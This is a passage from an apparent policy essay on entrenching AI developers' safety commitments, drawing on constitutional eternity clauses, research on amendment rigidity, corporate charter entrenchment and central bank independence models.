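But a ratchet makes withdrawal harder, not impossible. If the harder procedure let the developer withdraw in two thirds of the fierce cases, the promise would be worth 4.8, and the developer would still make it. Losing a freely revocable promise also harms the public less than it seems to, because that promise protected people only while it was easy to keep.

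A firm promise may also earn more goodwill. If that goodwill is worth 15 a year, even an irrevocable promise is worth 2.8 to the developer. The developer would still prefer the revocable promise, worth 10.8, unless outsiders had learned to discount it. If they valued the revocable promise at only 5 a year, it would be worth 1.8 to the developer, and the irrevocable promise would be the better choice. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after version 3.0 of its policy, so outsiders may already be discounting revocable promises. It is much less clear whether customers or investors would pay enough for a firmer one.

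The chilling effect should be smallest for safeguards that a developer already has. Anthropic has already paid to build its ASL-3 protections, so it would give up little by putting its promise to maintain them under a ratchet, unless it expects to break that promise.

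## Unamendable clauses and courts that enforce them

Under a ratchet rule, a large enough majority can still loosen a commitment. An eternity clause, a provision that the text itself declares unamendable, forbids the change whatever the majority. The best-known example is Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law.

### Article 79(3) of the Basic Law

Germany's parliament can amend most of the Basic Law by a two-thirds majority in both chambers. It has amended it more than 60 times, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Constitution of the Federal Republic of Germany*. Article 79(3) rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into federal states, their part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state.

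The drafters had seen the Weimar Republic fall. Most Weimar lawyers thought that a two-thirds vote of parliament could change anything in the constitution. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies in custody or in hiding, parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. An eternity clause would hardly have stopped the stormtroopers in the chamber. But it would have made it harder for the government to claim that it had taken power legally, a claim that helped persuade many judges and officials to cooperate.

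In practice, the Federal Constitutional Court has left parliament a lot of room. In the Basic Law's first seventy years, it struck down no amendments under Article 79(3). One of the hardest cases concerned a 1998 amendment that let police bug private homes to investigate particularly serious crimes, as a last resort and normally with a warrant from three judges. The Federal Constitutional Court (2004) upheld it. The court held that human dignity protects a core of private life, such as intimate talk between spouses, and that no crime is serious enough to justify listening in on it. The amendment did not mention this limit, but the court reasoned that the dignity clause still applied, so parliament could use its new power only to pass laws that respected the core.

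The court read a limit into the amendment, and it struck down the parts of parliament's law that did not respect that limit. Two of the eight judges dissented because they thought the amendment itself was unconstitutional and the court should not rescue it by adding a limit. Their objection had some merit, since nobody could have found that limit by reading the amendment. Still, parliament got most of what it wanted and the core stayed intact.

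The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* allowed Germany to ratify the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the European Union more powers, once parliament had corrected an accompanying law. The court also held that only the German people, by a direct decision, could give up the country's sovereignty to a European federal state. It left open whether Article 79(3) would bind the people themselves if they adopted a new constitution.

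### India's basic structure

India's constitution has no eternity clause. In 1967, the Supreme Court ruled that parliament could not amend fundamental rights, and in 1971 parliament passed an amendment declaring that it could. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery whose land was at risk under a state land reform, challenged this and other amendments.

In April 1973, the court decided by seven to six that parliament could amend any part of the constitution, including fundamental rights, but could not destroy its "basic structure". The majority argued that amending something means changing it while it continues to exist, so a power to amend does not include a power to replace. Infosys Prize's *Can courts help deliver social justice?* lists the supremacy of the constitution, democratic and republican government, federalism and the separation of powers among the features they named.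 The judges left the list open, and later judges have added to it.

The government reacted the next day. Verfassungsblog's *50 Years of Kesavananda Bharti* describes how it broke with tradition and passed over three senior judges, all of whom had ruled against it, to appoint a more junior one as chief justice. The doctrine survived anyway, and the court has used it against several amendments:

- In 1975, a lower court found the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, guilty of electoral malpractice. Parliament then put disputes over a prime minister's election beyond the reach of the courts. The Supreme Court struck that out, although it upheld her election under rules that parliament had changed retroactively.
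- In 1976, parliament declared that its amending power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. The court struck down both provisions in 1980, in the *Minerva Mills* case.
- Parliament had long kept a list of statutes in the constitution, called the Ninth Schedule, to shield them from legal challenge. The Supreme Court of India has held that additions made since the date of the Kesavananda judgment are open to review.
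- In 2015, the court struck down an amendment that gave the law minister and two outside members seats on a commission to choose judges. Senior judges had been choosing them, and they went back to doing so.

The first two cases support the doctrine best, since in both a government was using amendments to escape the law. The last is more awkward because the judges were ruling on their own power. Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in *Introduction*, a survey of constitutional unamendability in Europe, write that the objection to judges overruling a majority is most extreme when the judges have no textual basis for doing so.

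### The two-step loophole

Unamendable provisions, or eternity clauses, have become much more common. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, reports that at least one appeared in 17% of the world's constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those enacted between 1945 and 1988, and 53% of those enacted between 1989 and 2013. These figures count written provisions and don't measure enforcement. Some of the provisions protect political compromises of the moment rather than basic principles.

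Most unamendable clauses also don't protect themselves from repeal. If a clause forbids abolishing the republic but not repealing the clause itself, parliament can repeal the clause first and then abolish the republic, without breaking the letter of the constitution at either step. Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, listed collective ownership of the means of production among its unamendable principles. In 1989, parliament amended the list to remove it, and nobody asked the constitutional court to review the change.

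Lawyers disagree about whether parliament may first repeal an eternity clause and then amend what it protected. Some accept these two steps, and others would let parliament take both at once, since the result is the same. Roznai rejects both views and argues that courts should treat every eternity clause as protecting itself, because otherwise it would have almost no effect. He does think that even a removable clause forces a public debate and makes politicians hesitate. The safest fix is to list the eternity clause itself among the provisions that nobody may amend.

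Roznai argues that only the founding authority, which granted the amending power, can put something beyond that power's reach. In 1861, the US Congress proposed an amendment, never ratified, that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery. He argues that such a provision could not have protected itself, because whoever holds the amending power can undo what the same power has done.

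### Honduras and the guardian

The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to a single term and made that limit unamendable. It also made the clause that said so unamendable, so that legislators could not remove the limit by first repealing its protection. Any official who proposed changing the limit would lose office immediately. In 2009, the army flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country after he pushed for a vote on calling a constituent assembly, which his opponents saw as a plan to stay in power.

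Three years later, Congress dismissed and replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. The president of Congress at the time, Juan Orlando Hernández of the National Party, later became president of the country. Legislators from his party then asked the chamber to set aside the rules against promoting re-election, as Marsteintredet recounts, and a former president from the same party challenged the ban itself. They argued that it violated human rights treaties Honduras had signed.

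On 22 April 2015, the chamber unanimously agreed with them. Landau (2015) writes in *Honduras* that the country went from some of the toughest presidential term limits in the world to none. Hernández won a second term in 2017, in a disputed election that led to deadly violence.

Courts in Germany and India had reviewed amendments in order to protect their constitutions. The Honduran judges applied the same kind of review to their constitution's original text. Their most plausible argument was that the penalties for discussing a change to presidential term limits restricted free speech. But I-CONnect's *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* doubts that even these penalties threatened democracy seriously enough to justify intervention, and finds that the argument does not support removing the term limits themselves.

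Better wording would not have saved the ban, because the people with the final say on the text wanted it gone, or at least did not want to defend it. A court can also fail to protect a clause by doing nothing. Garlicki and Roznai's survey cites Turkey, where the constitutional court used to strike down amendments but became reluctant to as the governing party gained control of the judiciary.

### A core for a safety policy

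By Roznai's reasoning, a developer's board would achieve little by declaring part of its safety policy unamendable, because the board adopted the policy and can undo it. A protected core would have to come from an authority above the board, usually through the company's charter (formally, the certificate of incorporation), which the board cannot change without a stockholder vote.

Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, gives corporations a broad power to amend their charters, so its courts might not uphold a flat ban on amendment. But a charter can require a large supermajority for a particular change, and state law prevents anyone from getting around that requirement by first lowering it with a smaller vote.

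The core should be short, since every line in it is a line the company may be unable to correct. It could contain these rules:

- The company does not release a new frontier model until it has published an assessment of the model's risks.
- Someone outside management, with access to the full evidence, reviews that assessment.
- The company publishes any change to its safety policy, with reasons, before the change takes effect.
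- Management and the board cannot alter the reviewing body's membership, budget or access to information.
- The rules on this list, including this one, are part of the core.

Numerical thresholds belong outside the unamendable clause. A rule that applies when a model can complete a cyberattack that would take an expert 10 hours depends on a particular set of tests and on a guess about how much damage such a model could do. Either may be out of date within a year. A company that had locked in a score on Anthropic's quick biology tests, for example, would have been stuck with it after the tests stopped being informative. The German clause similarly protects the principles in two articles and leaves the details to ordinary amendment.

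The drawback of using principles is that someone has to interpret them. Suppose the board amends its policy to allow one-page risk assessments. The company would still comply with the letter of the core, because it would publish an assessment before each release. A reviewer could take the German court's approach and allow shorter assessments, provided that an outside expert could still use them to judge the danger.

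The reviewer should also compare each new version with the core, not just with the previous one. Garlicki and Roznai warn that a government can dismantle a democracy through small changes, none of which is a serious violation by itself. A company that revises its policy several times a year could weaken it in the same way without intending to.

### Who would enforce it

The reviewing body could be a group of trustees, an arbitral panel, a regulator or a court. Each would need someone with the right to bring a case (standing), enough information to decide it, and a remedy that stops the company in time.

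| Body | Standing | Information | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees could act on their own initiative, or on a complaint from staff or outside reviewers | Draft amendments, full risk assessments, and technical advisers of their own | Power to declare an amendment void before it takes effect |
| Arbitral panel | A party to a contract with the developer, such as a non-profit created for the purpose | Power to order the developer to hand over documents | A binding award, and an interim order against a release while the case is pending |
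| Regulator | The regulator could open a case itself or after a complaint | Power to inspect the company and demand documents | Power to block an amendment or halt a release, as well as to fine |
| Court enforcing the charter | Stockholders, and the trustees if the charter or the terms of their shares allow it | Evidence from the company, and expert witnesses | An injunction against the release, and a ruling that the amendment is void |

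Trustees would be the quickest to act, and Anthropic's already receive much of the information they would need, but they lack the power to void an amendment. Because they elect their own successors, management can't easily pack the trust as the Honduran Congress packed its court. The same arrangement also means nobody can correct trustees who drift from the trust's purpose or come to care most about their own position.

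An arbitral panel could include people who understand the models, and courts usually enforce awards without reopening the merits. But a panel can decide only the disputes that its founding contract assigns to it. Meta's Oversight Board, a private body that reviews the company's content moderation, has a similar limit. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its advice on policy does not, so when Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only criticise the change afterwards.

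A regulator doesn't depend on the company for its appointment or budget, though it does depend on the government of the day. It would also need a new legal power to reject a revised framework for violating its unamendable core. California's attorney general, for example, has no such power.

Judges are the most independent of the four, and Delaware's business court is used to deciding urgent takeover cases within weeks. Judges could easily establish whether a company had published an assessment before a release, but they would be reluctant to rule on whether the assessment was any good. Standing is the bigger problem, because someone who owns no stock generally can't sue over the company's charter, even if they fear a pathogen designed with a model's help.

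The best arrangement is probably to let trustees void an amendment and go to court if the board ignores them. The judges would then rule mostly on whether the trustees had acted within their powers. A developer that wanted to remove the core would have to win over both the trustees and the court, neither of which it appoints.

### Who could change the core

Jefferson's objection to the dead ruling the living and Waldron's objection to judges overriding legislatures are strongest against eternity clauses, because no majority can repeal them. Such clauses may also be dangerous, since people who can't change a rule legally may turn to a coup or a revolution if they want the change badly enough.

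Roznai replies that parliament and the people hold different powers. The people hold the power to make a constitution, which he calls primary constituent power, and they delegate to parliament a limited power to amend it. Parliament is like a trustee, who may manage the property but not give it away. On this view, an eternity clause takes nothing from the people. It reserves some changes for a wider founding process because they are too important for parliament to make in the people's name. Article 146 of the Basic Law provides for such a process by allowing the German people to replace the whole constitution.

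The reply depends on how well that wider process works. At reunification in 1990, West and East Germany could have drafted a new constitution and held a referendum, but they chose the quicker route of having the East join under the existing Basic Law. Hungary's case is more troubling because in 2011 a governing party with two thirds of the seats in parliament adopted a new constitution without a referendum. If the old constitution had contained an eternity clause, the same majority could have claimed to be the founding authority and discarded the clause along with the old text.

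A company also has a founding moment, when its first owners adopt a charter. Reopening that decision requires a stockholder vote, which includes more people than a board meeting but not those who bear most of the risk. A company can also replace its charter, as Hungary replaced its constitution, by merging with a new company or selling it the business. The new charter need not contain the old core, so the core would have to cover these transactions, for example by requiring any buyer to adopt it.

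OpenAI's 2025 restructuring came closer to a wider process, because the company needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. They negotiated safety and governance conditions before agreeing not to. They had this leverage because a charity controlled OpenAI, and state attorneys general supervise charities. Most companies have no public official in a similar role.

A developer could build a substitute by writing a charter that allows changes to the core only after six months of public comment and a published report from outside evaluators, and only with the consent of both the trustees and the stockholders. The public still wouldn't make the decision, and a private company can't order a public authority to take part. But without some route of this kind, a company can't use Roznai's defence, because there is no wider body that could decide whether to change an unamendable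 rule. A developer would do better to make its core extremely hard to change than to declare it permanent.

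## Whether amendment rules change how often texts are amended

A developer that makes part of its safety policy very hard to change assumes that the difficulty will keep the text as it is. Political scientists have tested this assumption on constitutions since the 1990s and disagree about the result.

### Scoring the difficulty of amendment

American states amend their constitutions far more often than the country amends the federal one. Missouri has amended its 1945 constitution more than 120 times, about 1.7 times a year, and ten other states amend theirs more often, according to the Show-Me Institute (2019). The federal Constitution has gained 27 amendments in more than 230 years.

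Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, used the American states' amendment record to measure how difficult constitutions are to amend. He broke each procedure into steps, such as a two-thirds vote or a referendum, estimated how much each step slowed amendment, and added up the estimates. He examined every amendment in the fifty states since 1776 and checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. Constitutions with harder procedures had fewer amendments, while longer ones had more, since a detailed text contains more that can go out of date. An equation combining length and difficulty closely predicted the amendment rates he observed among countries.

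A safety policy that lists test procedures and numerical thresholds is like a long constitution in that people will keep finding reasons to amend it, however strict the amendment rule is.

### Habit as the better predictor

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2015) used a much larger sample of up to 790 past and present constitutions. None of the procedural features they tested had a statistically significant effect, and some estimates went in the opposite of the expected direction. For example, larger required majorities were associated with more amendments. The best predictor of a country's amendment rate was its rate under the previous constitution. They treat that earlier rate as a measure of "amendment culture", a country's shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, regardless of the proposal.

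If they are right, a company's habits will determine how often it rewrites its safety policy, and a supermajority rule will make little difference.

But the past amendment rate is an awkward measure of culture. The previous constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, as *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out. By this measure Americans were extremely averse to amendment, but the rate mostly reflects the requirement that all thirteen states agree. Rhode Island's refusal in 1782 sank a proposal to let Congress tax imports, and New York sank a second version in 1786.

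### Tsebelis's reply

Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, generalises this objection. Suppose country A has always needed only a vote of parliament to amend its constitution and does so every two years, while country B has always needed a referendum as well and amends every ten. Each country's past rate predicts its present rate perfectly, so in a regression that includes the past rate, the rule will appear to explain almost nothing, even if it caused the whole difference. This problem arises in practice because democracies that replace their constitutions usually keep the old amendment rule.

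He also objects to including dictatorships, since an amendment clause can't restrain a ruler who ignores the constitution. He therefore studied 94 democracies, counting only their democratic years.

His rigidity index adds up the share of votes required from each elected body and from the voters. Greece needs three fifths in one parliament and half in the next, or the other way round, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. For two chambers, he raises the score the more their party makeup differs. Germany needs two thirds of both chambers, which differ by 0.281 on his measure, so it scores 2/3 × 1.281, or about 0.85. Lesser hurdles, such as a quorum, add only 0.01.

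On average, a country with a constitution one standard deviation more rigid than another's amended it about a third of a standard deviation less often. A result this strong would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0003), but rigidity accounts for only about 11% of the variation in how often countries amend.

*Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, a chapter from Tsebelis's later book, repeats the test on 103 democracies. The table shows the results of applying the chapter's simplest equations to three rules. The intervals are averages, and individual countries vary widely around them.

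| Amendment rule | Score | Predicted gap between years with any amendment | Predicted gap between years with an important amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of one chamber | 0.5 | 2.7 years | 5.7 years |
| The same, plus a referendum | 1.0 | 4.5 years | 10 years |
| The same, plus a referendum and the consent of an elected president | 1.5 | 12.5 years | 37 years |

Tsebelis asked experts on each country to grade its amendments by importance, and his team graded the amendments for countries where no expert replied.

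He expected rigidity to keep amendments rare. A flexible constitution allows frequent amendment but doesn't create demand for it, so he expected rates to vary much more among flexible countries. The data fit this pattern, especially for important amendments. The evidence that rigidity lowers the average amendment rate is weaker. Among the 72 countries that scored at least 8 out of 10 for democracy, the simple link between rigidity and the rate of the most important amendments was no longer statistically significant.

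The index also gives almost no weight to time. A second vote by the same parliament adds 0.01 whether it comes a week or a year later, although an election between the votes adds at least 0.5. Tsebelis's result is therefore some evidence that adding a second body makes a text harder to change, but hardly any about notice periods.

### Why the measures disagree

Tsebelis's index of constitutional rigidity has a correlation of 0.78 with one earlier index, 0.62 with Lutz's and only 0.09 with Ginsburg and Melton's. The indices disagree partly because constitution-makers use large majorities and multiple bodies as substitutes for each other. Among countries where one body must approve an amendment, 89% require a majority of at least two thirds, compared with 52% of countries where three bodies must approve. Bulgaria requires three quarters of a single chamber, whereas Ireland requires simple majorities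 in two chambers and a referendum. An index based on the size of majorities would rate Bulgaria as more rigid, while one based on the number of bodies would rate Ireland higher.

Some indices also include things other than rules. An earlier one by Ginsburg, Melton and Zachary Elkins included the actual frequency of amendment, so using it to explain that frequency would be circular.

An index based only on amendment rules does not measure whether politicians want amendments. One ranking puts Germany, Japan and the United States among the hardest constitutions to amend. Yet German legislators amend theirs regularly, while Japan has never amended its 1947 constitution. Japan's referendum requirement explains some of the difference. But Germany's main parties have often agreed on amendments, while Japan's have been divided for decades over the most prominent proposal, which concerns the armed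 forces.

Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, argue that an amendment rule can't be understood apart from the politics around it. The British parliament can change any constitutional rule by a simple majority, yet politicians usually hold back. Greece holds an election between its two votes on an amendment so that the people can have a say, but Greek voters normally choose a party for other reasons, so the election delays the amendment but mostly doesn't show whether the public supports it.

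*What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2019) looks for a direct measure of culture by comparing amendment rates in 54 countries with international survey scores for cultural attitudes. Countries where people dislike uncertainty amended their constitutions less. This approach avoids using past amendments to explain present ones, but researchers can choose from many attitudes and easily find an explanation afterwards for whichever one fits.

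The best test would follow one country through a change in its amendment rule while everything else stayed the same. Such changes are rare, with only three of Tsebelis's 94 democracies making one in the period he studied, and they tend to happen when a country's politics is changing too. There is also a selection problem, because a cautious country that would rarely amend anyway may choose a strict rule. The rule probably matters in democracies, but it is a poor predictor of what a particular country will do.

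### How long constitutions last

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) identified 792 constitutions adopted since 1789, with a mean lifespan of 17 years. They estimated that a new constitution had a 19% chance of lasting 50 years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years, which people often quote as the average.

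Elkins and his colleagues used each constitution's amendment procedure to estimate how likely it was to be amended in a given year, holding other conditions at their averages. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) describes a paper in which Ginsburg and Melton credit the long life of Norway's 1814 constitution to the ease of changing it. Yet the formal rule requires legislators to introduce an amendment before an election and pass it by two thirds afterwards, which is strict by the standards of a corporate safety policy. Norwegians amend the constitution often anyway, so the example supports habit as an explanation for frequent amendment at least as much as it supports a light rule.

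Tsebelis doubts the lifespan results, as he does the amendment results, because the sample includes dictatorships. Among the democratic constitutions in his own data that were more than a century old, six were flexible and three were rigid. This points the same way as the lifespan results, but he had data only on surviving constitutions and says it can't settle the question. In their book, Elkins and his colleagues also found that extremely flexible constitutions were more likely to be replaced.

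A safety commitment's survival matters only if its substance survives too, and a text can last a long time because people rewrote every important line. In practice, amendment preserves more of a text than replacement does. Elkins and his colleagues compared 92 features of constitutional texts before and after each kind of change, and found that the old and new versions had a correlation of 0.98 after a year with amendments and 0.53 after a replacement.

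### When amendment is blocked

A leader constrained by a constitution can comply with it, amend it, get a favorable interpretation of it, or get rid of it. Elkins and colleagues give the example of presidential term limits in Latin America. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their countries' limits amended. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela lacked the legislative votes to amend theirs, so they oversaw the writing of new constitutions with longer terms. Mexico's single-term limit held, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to the constitution's prestige.

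The US Constitution usually changes through reinterpretation rather than amendment. The Supreme Court struck down federal child labour laws in 1918 and 1922. Congress responded in 1924 with an amendment that would have allowed such laws, but by 1937 only 28 states had ratified it, eight short of the number required. The court then changed its mind about Congress's existing powers, and in 1941 it upheld a new federal ban. The country got what the amendment would have given it without changing the relevant text. Pozen and Schmidt (2021), in *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, argue that even the amendment procedure is less clear than lawyers assume, so it too has to be interpreted.

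Merrill (2018) argues in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* that if nobody can amend a text, nobody can easily correct a court's reading of it, and the court can't keep reversing itself without appearing to make things up. He suggests that when two laws could settle a dispute, judges should use the one that is easier to amend. Trustees enforcing an unamendable core could likewise decide disputes under the ordinary policy when possible.

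A government can depart from its constitution in practice without a court ruling. Japan's constitution says that the country will never maintain land, sea or air forces, but Japan has had all three since 1954, called the Self-Defense Forces. In 2014 the cabinet announced that the same words also allowed Japan to help defend an ally under attack. A company is in a similar position when management interprets its own policy and no outsider can object.

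Replacing a constitution bypasses its amendment rule entirely. The Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to an amendment. To avoid that requirement, the drafters of the US Constitution provided that it would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so.

These cases show that blocked amendments can come back by other routes, but not how often that happens. Contiades and Fotiadou think it is far from clear that informal change becomes more frequent as formal change becomes harder. There is some evidence that it does from Italy. A study that Tsebelis cites found that between 1956 and 1992 the constitutional court challenged laws more often when the parties whose votes were needed for an amendment were further apart politically, and so less able to overrule it. The study covers only one court, but the logic seems sound.

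### Frozen charters

In a 1939 referendum, about 92% of the Danes who voted supported a new constitution. It failed because the rules required yes votes from 45% of the whole electorate, and it received 44.5%.

Company charters can fail to change for the same reason. The oil refiner Phillips 66, for example, needs the votes of 80% of all outstanding shares to amend parts of its charter. If 85% of the shares vote, 94% of those votes must be in favour. If fewer than 80% vote, no amendment can pass.

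Many small investors hold shares through brokers and never say how they want to vote. Until 2012, the New York Stock Exchange let brokers vote those shares on many governance proposals. In the three years after it stopped them, 63 charter amendments failed despite overwhelming support from shareholders. Hirst's *Frozen Charters* estimates that 54 of them would have passed if the uninstructed shares supporting them had been voted. Hundreds more companies had provisions they could no longer realistically amend.

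When the exchange changed a rule about brokers, an 80% threshold that had been demanding became close to a ban on amendments, although none of these companies had decided to make its charter harder to change. The same could happen to a developer that puts a safety commitment in its charter and then sells shares to the public, as its ownership spreads.

Shareholders can't use their vote to strengthen a charter against the directors' wishes. Min (2021) notes in *Shareholder Voice in Corporate Charter Amendments* that only the board can propose an amendment, which shareholders may then reject. Dispersed shareholders may reject few amendments, because each has little reason to study the proposal.

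The best-known study of entrenchment in companies, by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell (2009), combined supermajority requirements for charter amendments and mergers with four other protections for incumbent managers. Companies with more of these protections had lower market values relative to their assets, but they may have adopted the protections because they were already weak. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe (2017) studied companies that adopted or dropped one of the protections, a staggered board, on which only some directors face election each year. They found no loss of value, and gains at companies that depended on innovation or on the trust of employees and customers. Comparing each company with itself over time gave a different result from comparing companies with each other, which is a reason for caution about studies that only compare countries with each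 other.

### Predictions for a safety framework

Anthropic revised its safety policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework once since the first edition of December 2023. Both companies can amend by a decision of their own board or management, so a difference in rules can't explain much of that gap. Tsebelis would expect such a gap under flexible rules, which allow amendments but don't cause them. The count also excludes changes that OpenAI made without revising the text, such as dissolving its Preparedness team.

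The constitutional studies give some support to the forecast that Anthropic would probably amend its policy less often, and make fewer major changes in particular, if it needed the trust's consent as well as the board's. We can only guess how much less often, because the figures for parliaments don't carry over to a small board. Dixon and Holden (2011) draw attention to the size of the voting body in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*. If each member independently has a 60% chance of voting yes, a group of nine reaches a two-thirds majority almost half the time, but a group of 99 does so only about one time in ten.

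The studies also count amendments without recording whether they loosened or tightened constraints, so a developer can't learn from them whether a strict rule would have stopped the bad revisions or the good ones. The survival data cover decades, whereas the oldest safety framework is three years old and the AI systems it covers change every few months.

A developer that adopts a strict amendment rule should still expect some pressure to change its commitments by other means. Managers might read "highly capable" more narrowly, move a commitment into a document they can change alone, or announce a new policy to replace the old one. An amendment rule would catch more of these changes if it also covered replacement texts and required the company to publish its official interpretations alongside its amendments.

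## Delegating safety decisions, on the model of independent central banks

Even if a safety policy is very hard to amend, managers still decide how it applies to the next model. A developer could instead give those decisions to people who don't run the business. Many governments similarly leave interest rates to a central bank whose governors they can't easily dismiss. The theory behind that arrangement explains how a promise can fail even when the person making it is sincere, competent and calm.

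### Why a sincere promise of low inflation fails

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and Robert Barro and David Gordon turned it into the standard model of monetary policy in 1983. A policymaker dislikes inflation, π, and wants output, y, to exceed its normal level by a target amount, k. He chooses inflation to minimise his loss:

π² + λ(y − k)²

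Here λ is the weight he puts on output relative to inflation. Output rises above normal only if inflation takes people by surprise:

y = a(π − πᵉ)

The term πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages. If prices rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. The number *a* measures how strongly output responds.

By the time the policymaker acts, people have already agreed their wages, so he takes πᵉ as given. His loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to π is zero:

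π + λa[a(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

But people understand his incentives and expect the inflation he will choose, so π = πᵉ and there is no surprise. Inflation is then π = λak, known as the inflation bias, and the country gets no extra output from it (y = 0).

Suppose that a and λ are both 1 and the policymaker wants output 4% above normal.

| Inflation people expect | What the policymaker does | Inflation | Output relative to normal | His loss |
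|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keeps a promise of zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 16 |
| 0% | Breaks the promise | 2% | +2% | 8 |
| 4% | Delivers what people expect | 4% | 0% | 32 |
| 4% | Delivers zero inflation anyway | 0% | −4% | 64 |

If people believed the policymaker's promise of zero inflation, he would do better by breaking it, so they don't believe it. Once they expect 4%, keeping the promise would cause a recession, so he allows 4% inflation. He fools no one, and his loss is twice what it would have been if people had believed the promise and he had kept it. This happens even though his judgment, unlike that of Ulysses, is never impaired.

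Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, objected that the central bankers he knew did not try to push output above normal, which would make k zero and remove the bias. Barro and Gordon also showed that reputation can reduce the bias, because a policymaker who breaks a promise today faces higher inflation expectations later.

### A strict banker, a contract and an override

Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In a numerical example, a banker who puts a quarter as much weight on output as the public does would produce inflation of 1% instead of 4%. The loss, as the public measures it, would fall from 32 to 17.

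A banker this strict responds less to shocks. If an oil crisis would cut output by two points, a policymaker with the public's preferences would accept an extra point of inflation to limit the fall to one point. The strict banker would accept only 0.4 points and let output fall by 1.6. Rogoff concluded that the best banker is stricter than the public but still cares about output.

Carl Walsh's remedy (1995) is to keep a central banker with ordinary preferences and penalise him for inflation. A penalty of 2λak per percentage point, or 8 in the example, exactly cancels the bias and leaves his response to shocks unchanged. But the economist Bennett McCallum pointed out that someone has to want to impose the penalty afterwards, so the contract moves the commitment problem to the government. A 1989 New Zealand law let the government dismiss the central bank's governor for missing an agreed inflation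 target. The governor kept his job when inflation rose above the target range in the mid-1990s.

In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, the government can overrule a central banker who is stricter on inflation than it is, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. After a small economic shock, overruling him isn't worth the penalty, so he sets policy as he prefers. After a large one, he moves just far enough towards the government's view to avoid being overruled. The power to overrule him therefore affects his decisions even if the government never uses it. Canada's finance minister, for example, can give the central bank a written directive but must publish it, and no minister has ever issued one.

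In 1994, Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished between a central bank's independence in choosing its goals and its independence in choosing the means to reach them. The British government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. The Federal Reserve has more freedom, because Congress requires it to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, but the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation.

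### Whether independence lowers inflation

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries from 0 to 1, using 16 features of their laws, including the governor's term, who could dismiss the governor, and how much the bank had to lend the government. Among rich countries, those with more legally independent banks had lower inflation. Among developing countries, legal independence was a poor predictor of inflation, but inflation was higher where governments replaced governors often. A similar gap is likely in a company between what its charter says about a safety body and how secure the body's members are.

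Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation, while Spain and New Zealand, whose banks were among the least independent, averaged about 8%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, which fits the model, in which expected inflation does not raise output.

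A comparison of sixteen countries can't show whether central bank independence caused the difference in inflation. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that a financial sector strongly opposed to inflation will lobby for both an independent bank and low inflation, so the two may occur together even if independence has no effect. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence had little effect on inflation after they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade and public debt. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled the results of earlier studies and found that journals had favoured statistically significant results, but that a real effect remained after they corrected for this.

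Salter (2026), in *Cook Case Tests The Limits Of Fed Independence*, calls the evidence on central bank independence "decidedly mixed" and thinks the rule of law may explain both independence and stable prices. He also revives Milton Friedman's objection that an independent bank has great power but answers to nobody. After the pandemic, the United States had its worst inflation in four decades, and nobody at the Federal Reserve lost a job over it. Independence probably helps where people generally obey the law, though how much is not well known.

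### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, President Trump said he was removing Governor Lisa Cook over alleged false statements on mortgage applications. She denies wrongdoing. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that the court ruled for her 5–4 in June 2026 because he had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond. According to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026), the court let him dismiss the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission the same morning, which ended similar protection at most other independent agencies.

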